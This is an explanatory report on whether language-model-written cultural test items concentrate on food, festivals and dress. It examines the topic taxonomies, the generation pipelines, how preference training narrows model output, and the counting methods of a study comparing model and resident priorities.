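# Model-written cultural test items and their concentration on food, festivals and dress

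## Cultural probes and the topic lists used to check them

A cultural probe is a question, assertion or scenario that researchers give a language model to find out what it knows or assumes about a culture. Researchers score many probes together as a probe set, often called a benchmark. They usually reduce the results to a single cultural competence score, most often average accuracy, which readers take to show how well the model handles the culture. Language models now write many of these probes. Critics say the model-written sets concentrate on food, festivals and dress, and neglect kinship, law, work, religious practice and etiquette.

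Food, festivals and dress are visible markers, the features of a culture that an outsider notices first. Kinship, law, work, religion in practice and etiquette are less visible domains. For example, a visitor can eat the local food and watch a festival without learning who inherits a house in that country.

Two invented probes about Egypt illustrate the contrast. The food probe asks which street dish combines rice, lentils and macaroni with tomato sauce and fried onions. The answer, koshari, is familiar to anyone who has read a Cairo menu. The inheritance probe describes a Muslim man who dies leaving one son, one daughter and no other heirs, and asks what share of the estate, after debts, Egyptian law gives the daughter. She receives a third and her brother two thirds. Answering this probe takes some knowledge of family, law and religion, and a wrong answer could cost a daughter money. A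 simple average over the probe set gives the two probes equal weight.

A cultural probe can be a multiple-choice question or an open one. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) call the multiple-choice kind discriminative probing and the open kind generative probing. They surveyed more than 90 papers and found no explicit definition of culture in any of them. For most of these papers, the choice of topics is the only working definition. A team that tests models on food and drink, for example, is in practice using food and drink to stand for the culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues call such stand-ins proxies.

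### Why researchers have models write probes

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) reviewed 127 publications in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It found that datasets of culture-specific concepts are often small because annotation, the paid human work of writing and labelling items, is expensive.

Suitable annotators are also scarce. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) built INDICA, a probe set on everyday customs in five regions of India. They recruited five participants per region and accepted only people who had lived there for most of their lives. Each of the 25 participants answered 611 questions, for a total of 15,275 answers. The questions took less human work. For each topic, the team wrote three to eight sample questions by hand, had OpenAI's GPT-4 extend the list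 to fifteen or more, and then reviewed every question themselves. INDICA still counts as model-written for the purposes of this report, even though people chose its broad domains and checked its wording.

Most of the multilingual studies in the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues compare four to eight languages, and very few datasets cover many regions. A model can draft questions about a hundred countries as readily as about one, but it may not be possible to check the drafts for all hundred, because checking needs the same scarce people.

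### Three claims inside one charge

The charge of concentration bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

To test the claim that probe sets have too many items on visible markers, a researcher needs a set's topic shares (the fraction of its items that fall under each topic) and a reference distribution to compare them with. Someone must choose and defend that reference distribution. If 40 of 100 probes concern food, we can't call that share high or low without an argument for what it should be. A large share might be reasonable, because people eat every day and rarely go to court.

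The claim that probe sets have too few items on less visible domains is separate from the claim that they have too many on food, festivals and dress. A set made up of football, geography and pop music would have hardly anything on food and nothing on inheritance. A set of 100 items could have 40 on food and still have 60 left for families, courts, offices, prayer and table manners. Gaps are also easier to demonstrate than excess, at least in extreme cases, because a set with no item on law has a gap under any reference distribution that includes law. The gap may still be deliberate. Madhusudan and colleagues, for example, excluded questions about institutional facts, such as government policies, because they wanted everyday knowledge.

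Counting topics cannot show whether probes are shallow, because shallowness is a matter of quality. Anthropologists distinguish thin from thick description, a distinction that Adilazuarda and colleagues bring into the discussion of language models. A thin description records from the outside what people in a group believe or do. A thick one adds their own account of the situation and of why they act as they do. The koshari probe is thin, and so is the inheritance probe, since a model can recite a fraction from a statute without understanding what happens in families. In a thicker version, the brother would ask his sister to leave him the land and take cash, and the model would have to explain what she might weigh before answering and how her relatives would see a refusal.

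Items about food can also test deeper cultural knowledge. For example, a guest might decline a second helping, and when the host insists, have to work out whether the host is sincere. Answering correctly takes more than knowledge of food. A probe set could therefore test rank, hospitality and religious duty entirely through meals, while another with ideal topic shares could consist of trivia. A table of topics alone doesn't show how deep the items are.

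### The same complaint in schools

Teachers debated a version of this issue long before language models existed. In *How Well Are We Nurturing Racial and Ethnic Diversity?*, Derman-Sparks describes a "tourist-multicultural" curriculum for young children, which she ranks as the most common problem in multicultural teaching. In her example, children learn about Chinese Americans only at Chinese New Year. The class builds a dragon, parents come in "Chinese" clothing, everyone helps to cook a "Chinese" dish, and the children play with chopsticks. They do not learn "how other people live, work, and interact".

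That example contains all three claims. The holiday takes up much of the timetable, ordinary life is missing from it, and Derman-Sparks regards even the treatment of the holiday as superficial. She lists family relations, language, stories, spiritual life, household customs and relatives' work as the places where children actually encounter culture, and her list is nearly the same as a list of the less visible domains.

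British teachers had the same complaint. *Saris and samosas won't beat bigotry*, an article in the teachers' magazine Tes, returns to Mike Cole's argument that pictures of Bangladesh, samosas and saris encouraged an aura of cultural superiority. The article lists food, religion and the arts as the usual "safe" topics. Religion may be on that list because a lesson on it can easily become a lesson on costumes and candles. This is why the criticism of probe sets refers to religion "in practice", which would include a question about how a shift worker fits prayers into the day but not one about the date of Eid, which is about a festival.

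None of these writers wanted to get rid of the holidays. A later guide from Redleaf Press, a publisher for early childhood teachers, describes the original criticism as one of overuse and calls the "no-holiday" policy that some people adopted in response regrettable. The schools' debate isn't evidence about what models write, but it shows that people can produce this clustering on their own. A lopsided model-written set should therefore be compared with a human-written one before anyone blames the model.

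### Three taxonomies and their original uses

Testing the complaint that probes concentrate on food, festivals and dress requires sorting and counting them using a taxonomy, a fixed scheme of cultural topics. Three taxonomies are important here, but none was designed to measure this concentration.

The oldest of these topic lists is the Outline of Cultural Materials. The Human Relations Area Files, a research agency based at Yale since 1949, uses it to index ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of the peoples they study. Indexers code the texts paragraph by paragraph, so readers can find every passage on a subject such as food storage across many societies without knowing the local words for it. Each code has three digits, two for the general subject and a third for the subdivision, according to a library guide from Truman State University. Madhusudan and colleagues, who drew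 INDICA's domains from the Outline, report that the Outline has more than 90 main categories and more than 700 subcategories.

MKB's *Outline of Cultural Materials (OCM)*, the version that the Museum der Kulturen in Basel uses for its library, defines its categories in detail. Clothing (29) has separate entries for normal garb, special garments, accessories, manufacture and laundering. Kinship (60) ranges from words for relatives to the avoidance of mothers-in-law. Codes 67 to 69 cover law, offences and sanctions, but only in societies with formal legal institutions. An informal hearing before a village headman goes under Community, at 627, so a count of code 67 alone would miss law in societies without courts. Inheritance is coded under Property, so the invented probe about the Egyptian daughter would not count towards law or kinship.

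The Outline covers a wide range of topics, but it can't serve as a reference distribution as it stands. It has more headings for subjects on which somebody had a lot of material to file. The MKB version, for example, has dozens of extra codes for weaving, knotting and dyeing, with entries for quilts and Kashmir shawls, because the museum developed a special index for its literature on textiles. Weighting every code in that version equally would produce a probe set with too many items about textiles.

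The list of 21 semantic domains comes from linguistics. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested whether words that translate each other mean the same thing, using 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. For each pair of languages, they found the words used in contexts most like those of a given word, translated these neighbours into the other language, and measured whether they stood in similar relations to the given word's translation. To compare areas of vocabulary, they grouped the meanings by the chapters of the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a collection of word lists for comparing languages, which gave domains of 12 to 136 meanings each.

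The 21 domains include food and drink, clothing and grooming, and kinship. They also include function words, quantity, motion and spatial relations, which would be a poor choice for a fifth of a cultural probe set. Festivals, law, work, religion and etiquette have no domain of their own, although the dictionary series has chapters on law and on religion and belief.

Adilazuarda and colleagues brought the list into the study of language models, using it to sort the papers in their survey. They describe its 21 items as domains whose use is strongly influenced by culture, which is more than the original study supports. In that study, Thompson and colleagues found that societies with similar cultures had more similar meanings for food and drink (a correlation of 0.29), but they found no statistically significant relation for motion, basic actions, emotion or cognition. The survey also gives festivals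 as an example of a semantic topic, though none of the 21 domains covers them.

The newest scheme is the Cultural Taxonomy that Liu and colleagues drew up to organise their review. It has eleven elements in three branches. The ideational branch holds Concepts, Knowledge, Values, Norms and Morals, and Artifacts. The linguistic branch holds Dialects, and Styles, Registers and Genres. The social branch holds Relationship, Context, Communicative Goals and Demographics. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used the scheme to label both web text and cultural benchmarks, and split Values into four, which made fourteen categories.

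These categories group cultural knowledge by the kind of thing a person knows rather than the part of life it belongs to. Cuisines and holidays are both Concepts, while father and son fall under Relationship, as do colleagues. Religion has no category of its own, and the automatic pipeline built by Al Ghussin and colleagues assigned a cluster of American web pages on Christianity to general values.

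| Topic | Outline of Cultural Materials | Thompson and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Own headings (processing, consumption) | Food and drink | None; cuisines are Concepts |
| Dress | Own heading (Clothing) | Clothing and grooming | None |
| Festivals | No main heading; split between holidays and religious ceremonial | None | None; holidays are Concepts |
| Kinship | Own headings (Kinship, Kin Groups) | Kinship | None; father and son are a Relationship |
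| Law | Own heading | None | None; nearest is Norms and Morals |
| Work | Own heading (Labor) | None | None; colleagues are a Relationship |
| Religion | Own headings (beliefs, practices) | None | None |
| Etiquette | Subdivision of Interpersonal Relations | None | None; nearest is Norms and Morals |

Researchers can test most of the charge only with the Outline. The 21 domains let them compare food and dress with kinship, but with nothing else on the list. The Cultural Taxonomy is even less useful for this purpose, because a set of only recipes and a set of only proverbs could both be classified entirely as Concepts.

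### Where a bride's dress belongs

Even when a taxonomy has the right headings, someone has to judge where each probe belongs. Madhusudan and colleagues give the traditional colour of a wedding dress as an example of knowledge that varies between cultures. In the Outline, a probe on that colour fits equally well under Special Garments (292), which covers festive clothing and costumes for special statuses, and under Marriage, which has a subdivision for weddings. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, it could count as a Concept, as a norm about what brides should wear, or as Context, for which they give a wedding as an example.

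How balanced a set of probes looks can depend on how items that fit two topics are classified. Suppose that 30 probes in a set of 100 concern clothing, including 12 about what brides wear, and that 5 others concern kinship and marriage. If the bridal items are counted under dress, dress has a 30% share and kinship and marriage has 5%. If they are counted under kinship and marriage, the shares are 18% and 17%.

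Some INDICA questions fit more than one topic. One, filed under Finance, asks at what times of year shops most commonly offer discounts, but the agreed answer in every region is a festival: Diwali in most, Diwali and Pongal in the South, and Durga Puja in the East. Another, filed under Communication, asks how people show without speaking that they are full after a meal, and would fit equally well under Food or etiquette. A workable rule is to file each probe by what a person must know to answer it. A question about the colour of a wedding dress requires knowledge of a garment, while one about which family pays for it requires knowledge of what in-laws owe each other. Coders can also give an item several labels, but the topic shares then add up to more than 100% and cannot be compared directly with a reference distribution.

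Al Ghussin and colleagues had two annotators independently assign 100 topics from web text to the fourteen categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators could not agree on a category for 15 of the topics even afterwards. On the other 85, a language model's labels matched the human consensus only 22.4% of the time. When the team coded whole benchmarks, allowing several labels for each, the two coders' sets of labels overlapped by 43% on average and usually had at least one label in common. Web topics are messier than single questions, and a scheme with a clear food category should give better agreement than one without. Even so, a ten-point difference between two probe sets means little unless the researchers report how often a second coder would have put the items in the same categories.

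## How a generation pipeline settles the topics

Researchers settle much of a probe set's topic mix before a model writes anything. A generation pipeline, the series of steps that turns a plan into finished items, usually starts with a category list, the topics that researchers fix in advance. They may then pick seed concepts, which are words or phrases for the model to start from, and put a few example items in the prompt. The model writes items by sampling, drawing each word at random according to learned probabilities. The researchers then delete duplicates and items that fail a quality check. Not every team takes every step, but any of these steps can change the share of items on each topic.

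In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), Tonga, Liu and colleagues built the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (CCKG) by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write assertions about life in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. Each assertion links two actions, as in "if a person gives a gift, that person gets thanked". The team wanted to find out how much cultural knowledge the model held, so the assertions count as cultural probes.

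### The category list

A team turns its idea of what a culture consists of into a list of headings. A topic missing from the list appears in the test only if an item under another heading happens to touch on it.

Tonga and colleagues, not GPT-4o, chose the topics of the CCKG. They adapted the 11 topics and 65 subtopics from IndoCulture, a human-written test of commonsense reasoning about eleven Indonesian provinces, and used the same list for all five countries. The topics are food, weddings, habits, art, daily activities, family relationships, pregnancy and children, death, religious holidays, traditional games and socio-religious life. No topic covers law or work. Inheritance is a single subtopic under death, alongside mourners' clothes.

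Eighteen of the 65 subtopics (28%) concern food, dress or religious holidays, counting eating habits, wedding food, wedding clothes and mourning clothes. Ten concern family relationships, pregnancy or raising children. For this list, the complaint about missing topics therefore holds for law and work but not for kinship, and the model did not choose the topics in either case.

Other teams fixed their topics just as early. For *DIWALI* (2025), Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar chose 17 facets of Indian culture in a brainstorming session: clothing, textiles, jewellery, food, drinks, festivals, rituals, traditions, dance forms, traditional games, religion, arts, states and capitals, places, languages and dialects, architectural styles, and names. For *SANSKRITI* (2025), Maji, Kumar and colleagues sorted 21,853 multiple-choice questions about India under 16 attributes, including cuisine, costume, festivals,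 medicine, transport and nightlife. Tourism, festivals and history have the most questions, and religion has noticeably fewer.

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is limited to six topics: food, beverages, clothing, books, music and transportation. The researchers wanted concrete parts of daily life that they could compare across languages. Their method counts the named things in a model's text, such as dishes and song titles. Kinship would probably have been hard to include, because family duties, such as a nephew's to his uncle, often have no name to count.

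CUNIT has the narrowest list of topics, covering only clothing and food. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *How Well Do LLMs Identify Cultural Unity in Diversity?* A CUNIT question names a concept from one country, such as the American bridal veil, and asks which of two concepts from another country is more like it in who uses it, when they use it and what it signifies. The team took its concepts from Wikipedia's categories for clothing and cuisine by country.

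The five collections differ in how much of the content a model wrote:

| Collection | Who chose the topics | Where the items came from | Model-written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCKG | Researchers, adapting a human-made Indonesian set | GPT-4o wrote the assertions | Yes |
| DIWALI | Researchers | GPT-4o and web searches supplied the concepts; a researcher checked each one | Partly |
| SANSKRITI | Researchers | Forty annotators wrote questions from web pages | No |
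| MAKIEval | Researchers | Researchers wrote prompt templates; native speakers reviewed them | No; the tested models write only the answers |
| CUNIT | Researchers | Wikipedia supplied the concepts and a template the wording | No; ChatGPT only picked out relevant excerpts |

None of the five lists has a heading for law or work, and only the CCKG has one for family relationships. Five collections are too few to represent the whole field, but studying a model's habits would not explain why SANSKRITI has so many questions on festivals.

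### Seed concepts and example items

The next step turns headings into specific things to write about, and it can make some headings much larger than others. Sahoo and colleagues' 17 facets contain 8,817 concepts, an average of about 519 each, but food has 1,419 and dance forms 1,105. Some of this imbalance was unavoidable, since India has a limited number of states and capitals to list. The choice of sources probably mattered too. Sahoo and colleagues report that a simple prompt to GPT-4o produced concepts from Wikipedia, whose coverage of India they considered too limited, so they added web searches and looked for the official culture and tourism websites of each state and territory. Tourism offices have much more reason to describe local dishes and dances than to describe how families divide land.

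Wikipedia has its own imbalances. Li and colleagues counted 351 clothing concepts and 209 food concepts for India in its categories, compared with 143 and 195 for China. These numbers depend on which articles Wikipedia's editors wrote and how they categorized them, so they don't show that clothes matter more in India than in China.

The CCKG has no separate list of seeds. Its first prompt has slots for the country and the subtopic, so GPT-4o received a separate request for each subtopic, such as breakfast in Egypt or inheritance matters in Egypt. But the assertions from this first round then became the seeds for three more rounds. In these, GPT-4o took assertions about what someone would do after a given action, filled in the steps between the two actions, and continued the story from the second.

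This expansion can widen an early gap between subtopics. If wedding traditions start with 20 assertions that qualify for expansion and inheritance starts with 10, weddings get twice as many new branches in the next round. Tonga and colleagues carried at most six assertions per action into the next round, which limits the size of each branch but not the number of branches in a subtopic.

Example items give the model a pattern to copy. INDICA gave GPT-4 separate samples for each topic, so they could affect the questions it wrote about money or meals but not whether it covered those topics. A single prompt with five mixed examples, three of them about festivals, would be riskier because the model might copy the proportion of topics as well as the style.

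The CCKG prompts contain no example assertions, but they require each assertion to specify which action comes before or after another. Ceremonies and cooking suit this form well because they consist of steps. Inheritance suits it less well because the model can easily write that relatives meet to divide the estate after a father's death, and may never state the fraction that the daughter receives. This is an interpretation of the prompt, and Tonga and colleagues did not measure the effect.

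### Sampling and the pull of familiar answers

The sampling step turns prompts into raw items. The CCKG prompt asked for "as many" statements "as possible" on each subtopic, so GPT-4o determined the number. Sixty-five requests that differed only in subtopic could have produced, for example, thirty statements on breakfast and eight on inheritance. Tonga and colleagues published totals by country and language rather than by topic.

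A model has much more freedom when the prompt names a country but no topic. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some reason to expect it to favour familiar answers in that case, although none of them asked a model to write cultural probes.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that raters preferred when they compared several.

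Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters themselves push models towards the familiar. They call the tendency typicality bias: given two equally good answers, people prefer the one that reads more like text they have seen before. To test for it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then used each answer's probability under a base model as a measure of how typical it was. *Verbalized Sampling* models the rating like this:

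rating = true quality + α × log(base-model probability) + noise

If raters had no typicality bias, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base model GLM 4.5. But quality includes more than correctness. A more predictable answer may also be clearer, so some of the estimated bias may be a fair reward for good writing.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. The usual method rewards a model for high ratings and penalises it for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal outcome of training is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to:

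(base-model probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 increases the lead of the most probable answer. Suppose a base model generates one of three equally good questions about Egypt, with a 50% chance of a question about koshari, 30% for a wedding custom and 20% for inheritance. With an illustrative γ of 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The formula applies to whole answers, not topics, so it predicts more questions about food only if the base model's most probable questions are about food.

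Raters can't be the whole explanation, because models also lose variety before preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

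| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons step by step) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think version had learned to imitate just two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data matters as well as the training method. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct version began its fine-tuning from a copy of the Think version.

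Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. But variety also fell in story writing, where there is no single correct answer. The difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in the finished Think and Instruct versions, even though a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think version's wording became more varied as its content narrowed. A team that uses such a model to write probes might get well-made questions that are worded differently but cover the same few topics.

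It is less clear where a model's favourite answers come from. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning strongly amplified preferences already present in the base model but did not create new ones under the same conditions. How often something appeared in the pretraining text did not, on its own, predict which answers the model would favour. But *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. On either account, counting how often web pages mention festivals would not be enough to predict how often a model writes about them.

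Using several models might not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models. Extra training on a particular culture may reduce variety further. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), such training raised models' scores for agreement with the target groups by 1.7 to 11.9, while the diversity of their responses fell substantially.

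However, the evidence that models converge is weaker than it first appeared. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look less alike. They also repeated the study's best-known example by asking 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the answers also included 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so 80.5% is close to a worst case.

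Most of the rare metaphors appeared only when a model offered several to choose from. This suggests that the form of a request affects how many less familiar answers a model gives, and *Verbalized Sampling* tested this directly. On a diversity scale from 0 to 100, jokes scored 30.0 when the researchers asked for one at a time, 58.8 when they asked for a list of five, and 62.5 when they asked for five with a probability attached to each. For poems the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities added little or nothing to a plain request for every answer in one list. The CCKG prompt already asks for a list, so it should produce less repetition than a pipeline that requests one question per call.

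A model that writes a narrow set of items may still be able to cover other topics. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes work in which models repeatedly gave the same answer when asked for random draws from a distribution, yet described that distribution correctly in a single reply. By analogy, a model that writes ten festival questions in a row might still include inheritance and labour law in an outline of topics.

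### Removing duplicates

Deduplication keeps only items that differ enough from one another. If a model keeps writing the same question, deleting the copies makes the mix more even. In the experiment on metaphors for time, keeping one example of each comparison would reduce the river metaphor from 80.5% of answers to 1 item in 37. Deduplication helps much less when a model writes many different questions on one subject. For example, a question about the lamps at Diwali and another about the sweets are both worth keeping, even though both are about a festival.

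This step must have had little effect on the CCKG's mix of topics. Tonga and colleagues removed duplicates and badly formed items, which reduced the English assertions from 38,858 to 37,363 and those in the other languages from 17,043 to 16,709. Even if every deleted English assertion had come from the same topic, no topic's share could have changed by more than about four percentage points.

An earlier similarity check may have mattered more. During the expansion rounds, the pipeline compared each new action with those already in the collection and replaced it with an existing one if the two had a similarity score above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, they still scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Those percentages don't carry over to the CCKG, because the study compared longer texts and may have used different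 software, but the pipeline could also have replaced new actions that differed in meaning from the existing ones.

A similarity check could wrongly merge more items about law than about food, although Tonga and colleagues did not test this. "The daughter receives a third" and "the daughter receives half" are nearly identical as text but describe very different inheritances, while two Egyptian dishes usually have different names and ingredients.

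### Quality filters

The last step filters the distinct items, keeping those that someone judges good enough. CUNIT shows how much a filter can change the mix of topics. Li and colleagues kept only concepts with fairly detailed Wikipedia articles, and dropped those for which they found information in just one of three areas (users, occasions and significance). For India, this left 12 clothing concepts and 17 food concepts, and clothing's share fell from 63% to 41%. For China, clothing's share rose from 42% to 60%, although nobody set out to change the balance between food and clothing in either country.

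None of these teams tested whether filters also remove items about law and religion. The claim that they do is an inference from the filters' selection criteria.

Many filters favour items that someone can check. For DIWALI, a researcher dropped concepts without a working link and compared the rest with a second source, usually a government portal or, failing that, Wikipedia. MAKIEval looks up every dish, garment or song in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and leaves it unresolved if no suitable entry exists. Festivals and dishes have such pages, and so do some laws. Such a filter might favour a statute, which anyone can look up, over an informal hearing before a village headman, which may have left no written record.

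Filters that require agreement remove more probes on contested topics. Suppose a team has 50 probes about festivals and 50 about religion in practice, such as whether a shift worker may combine two prayers. Five local people answer each probe, and the team keeps it only if at least four choose the answer in the key. If each person chooses that answer 90% of the time for festivals and 60% of the time for religious practice, about 46 festival probes and 17 religious practice probes will survive. Religious practice drops from half of the set to roughly a quarter because the filter discards probes on which believers disagree, just as it discards faulty ones.

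A third kind of filter keeps only what is distinctive to one country. Tonga and colleagues had native speakers judge whether samples of the CCKG's assertions were specific to the country or common to many. They used these judgments only to evaluate the collection, but the results show how much a filter would have removed. Evaluators considered 80.8% of the English assertions about China to be culturally specific, 40.0% of those about England, and only 13.4% of the Arabic assertions about Egypt. Such a filter would probably keep koshari, a dish of lentils and rice, but remove the rule that gives a son twice his sister's share of an inheritance, because many other Muslim countries apply the same rule. It would do so even though the rule affects far more in an Egyptian family's life than koshari does.

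## What models bring up when they choose the topics

To find out which topics a model prefers, a researcher has to leave the topic out of the prompt and count the topics the model chooses. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for model-written cultural questions. The evidence comes from related tasks, in which models described countries, wrote assertions about cultures or told stories.

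*Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between what people in nine countries consider important in their own culture and what three models mention when a user asks about those countries. It reports that the models over-represented almost every topic, from food to moral values. This pattern differs from a fixation on visible markers, and much of it may come from how the researchers counted.

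### What residents named

The human answers come from an earlier survey, which Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*. They questioned 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. *Cultural Authenticity* uses the answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. The survey included an open question about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" people considered most important.

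Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the answers into 11 facets, or broad topics, with an extra label for anything else. The researchers checked 258 of the labelled answers and judged 97% of the labels accurate. Each country's Cultural Importance Vector lists each label's share of the country's total.

On average, 45% of answers fell under architecture and physical spaces, 14% under social practices and customs, 7% under cuisine, 3% under events and 1.5% under fashion. Cuisine, events and fashion together made up less than 12%. The shares varied considerably by country. Cuisine accounted for 14.3% of the answers for France and 1.4% for India, while religious rituals accounted for 9.9% for India and 0.8% for South Korea.

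The architecture facet includes physical spaces of any kind, so an Italian answer that named the Colosseum and Vesuvius counted as architecture. Kinship, law and work have no facet, so when a Brazilian named family, education and financial difficulty, the answer counted as values. The comparison therefore can't show whether models neglect kinship, law or work.

The question probably favoured landmarks, since it mentions artifacts first. In another question from the same survey, people chose the three most important of 19 social identities when thinking about culture. Across all 13 countries, 48% chose religion or tradition, 39% chose family and 11% chose occupation. The list did not include buildings or food, so these answers don't show that people consider family more important than landmarks. But they show that the same people can seem to care mostly about monuments, or mostly about religion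 and family, depending on the question.

### What the models mentioned

To collect the models' responses, the researchers started from five requests that *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) had used to get descriptions of cities. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help turn these into 85 prompt templates, such as "Describe the culture of [country] in detail". They ran each template five times for each country on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave 425 responses per country from each model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

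Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed every facet that each response mentioned. A response got a 1 for each facet that was present and a 0 for each that was absent, regardless of how much it said about it. One sentence on festivals counted as much as five paragraphs on temples. The researchers turned these marks into a Cultural Representation Vector:

share of a facet = responses that mention the facet ÷ total mentions of all facets

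For example, if 400 of the 425 responses about Japan mentioned cuisine and the responses contained 3,400 facet mentions in all, cuisine's share would be 11.8%.

*Cultural Authenticity* shows these model profiles as radar charts, without the numbers. Van Liemt and colleagues conclude from the charts that models give too much weight to all the facets equally. That can't be literally true, because the models' shares and the human shares each add up to 100%. If the models' shares are too high for most facets, they must be too low for at least one, and only architecture has a large enough human share to make up the difference.

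The researchers single out performance and art, cuisine, and values as facets that the models weighted badly. Of these, only cuisine is a visible marker. The researchers concluded from the charts that values came up too often in the models' responses, whereas a bias toward food, festivals and dress should have made values too rare.

They also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched residents' priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend.

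### One label for people, many for models

The residents and the models had different tasks. The survey asked residents what was most important, whereas only about a fifth of the 85 model templates mention culture, and 16 ask for everything the model knows. A few are stranger, such as "Outline steps for describing" a country, which invites a checklist of topics. Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and defend it by arguing that real users send requests like these. That is a fair reason to study such requests, but answers to a request for everything do not show which topics a model would rank as most important.

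The labelling rules differed as well. The published instructions for the survey answers require Gemini to choose one category for each answer, but some of the paper's example answers have several labels. A French answer about bread, berets and gestures has three.

The published percentages imply that the vectors use one label per person. In all nine countries, they convert into whole numbers of answers that add up exactly to the number of people surveyed. In Italy, for instance, they correspond to 265 answers on architecture, 64 on performance and art, 59 on cuisine and so on, for a total of 529, the number of people who took part. The French respondent therefore counted once, while a model response that named bread, berets and gestures counted three times.

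This difference alone can make a model's shares more even. Since no facet can appear in more than 100% of the responses, its share can't exceed 1 divided by the average number of facets per response. If the average response mentions eight facets, no share can exceed 12.5%. For architecture to reach the residents' 45%, the average response could mention at most about 2.2 facets. In the example that accompanies the labelling instructions, a four-sentence text about Japan gets five labels.

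A hypothetical model with exactly the same priorities as the average resident shows how large the effect could be. Each of its long texts combines 20 survey answers drawn at random, so a facet that makes up a share p of the answers appears in a text with probability 1 − (1 − p)^20. Architecture appears in practically every text, cuisine in 78% and fashion in 25%. The table shows the shares under each way of counting, leaving out the 2.9% of answers that fitted no facet.

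| Facet | One label per answer (survey average) | All facets labelled in texts of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2% | 14.9% |
| Social practices and customs | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Cuisine | 7.2% | 11.6% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Communication | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Performance and art | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Important figures | 3.4% | 7.5% |
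| Religious rituals | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Events | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Fashion | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Sports | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The combined share of cuisine, events and fashion rises from 11.6% to 22%, although the imaginary model gives them no more weight than residents do. Values, communication and art rise by similar amounts. The researchers' charts show a similar pattern, with nearly every topic over-represented. Real responses are not random bundles of survey answers, so the calculation doesn't prove that the models share residents' priorities, but it shows that the study can't distinguish a model with different priorities from one that writes longer responses.

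The counting rule could also affect the comparison between countries. One of the study's two main measures of agreement is cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that gave all 11 facets equal shares for every country would score 0.68 for France but only 0.50 for Japan, because architecture dominates the Japanese answers more than the French ones. Part of a model's apparent difficulty with Japan could therefore come from how evenly people in each country spread their answers. This can't be the full explanation, since Gemini showed no trend with distance from the United States.

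A better comparison would give the models the survey question, keep their answers as short as people's, and assign each answer one label.

### Why the models' errors look alike

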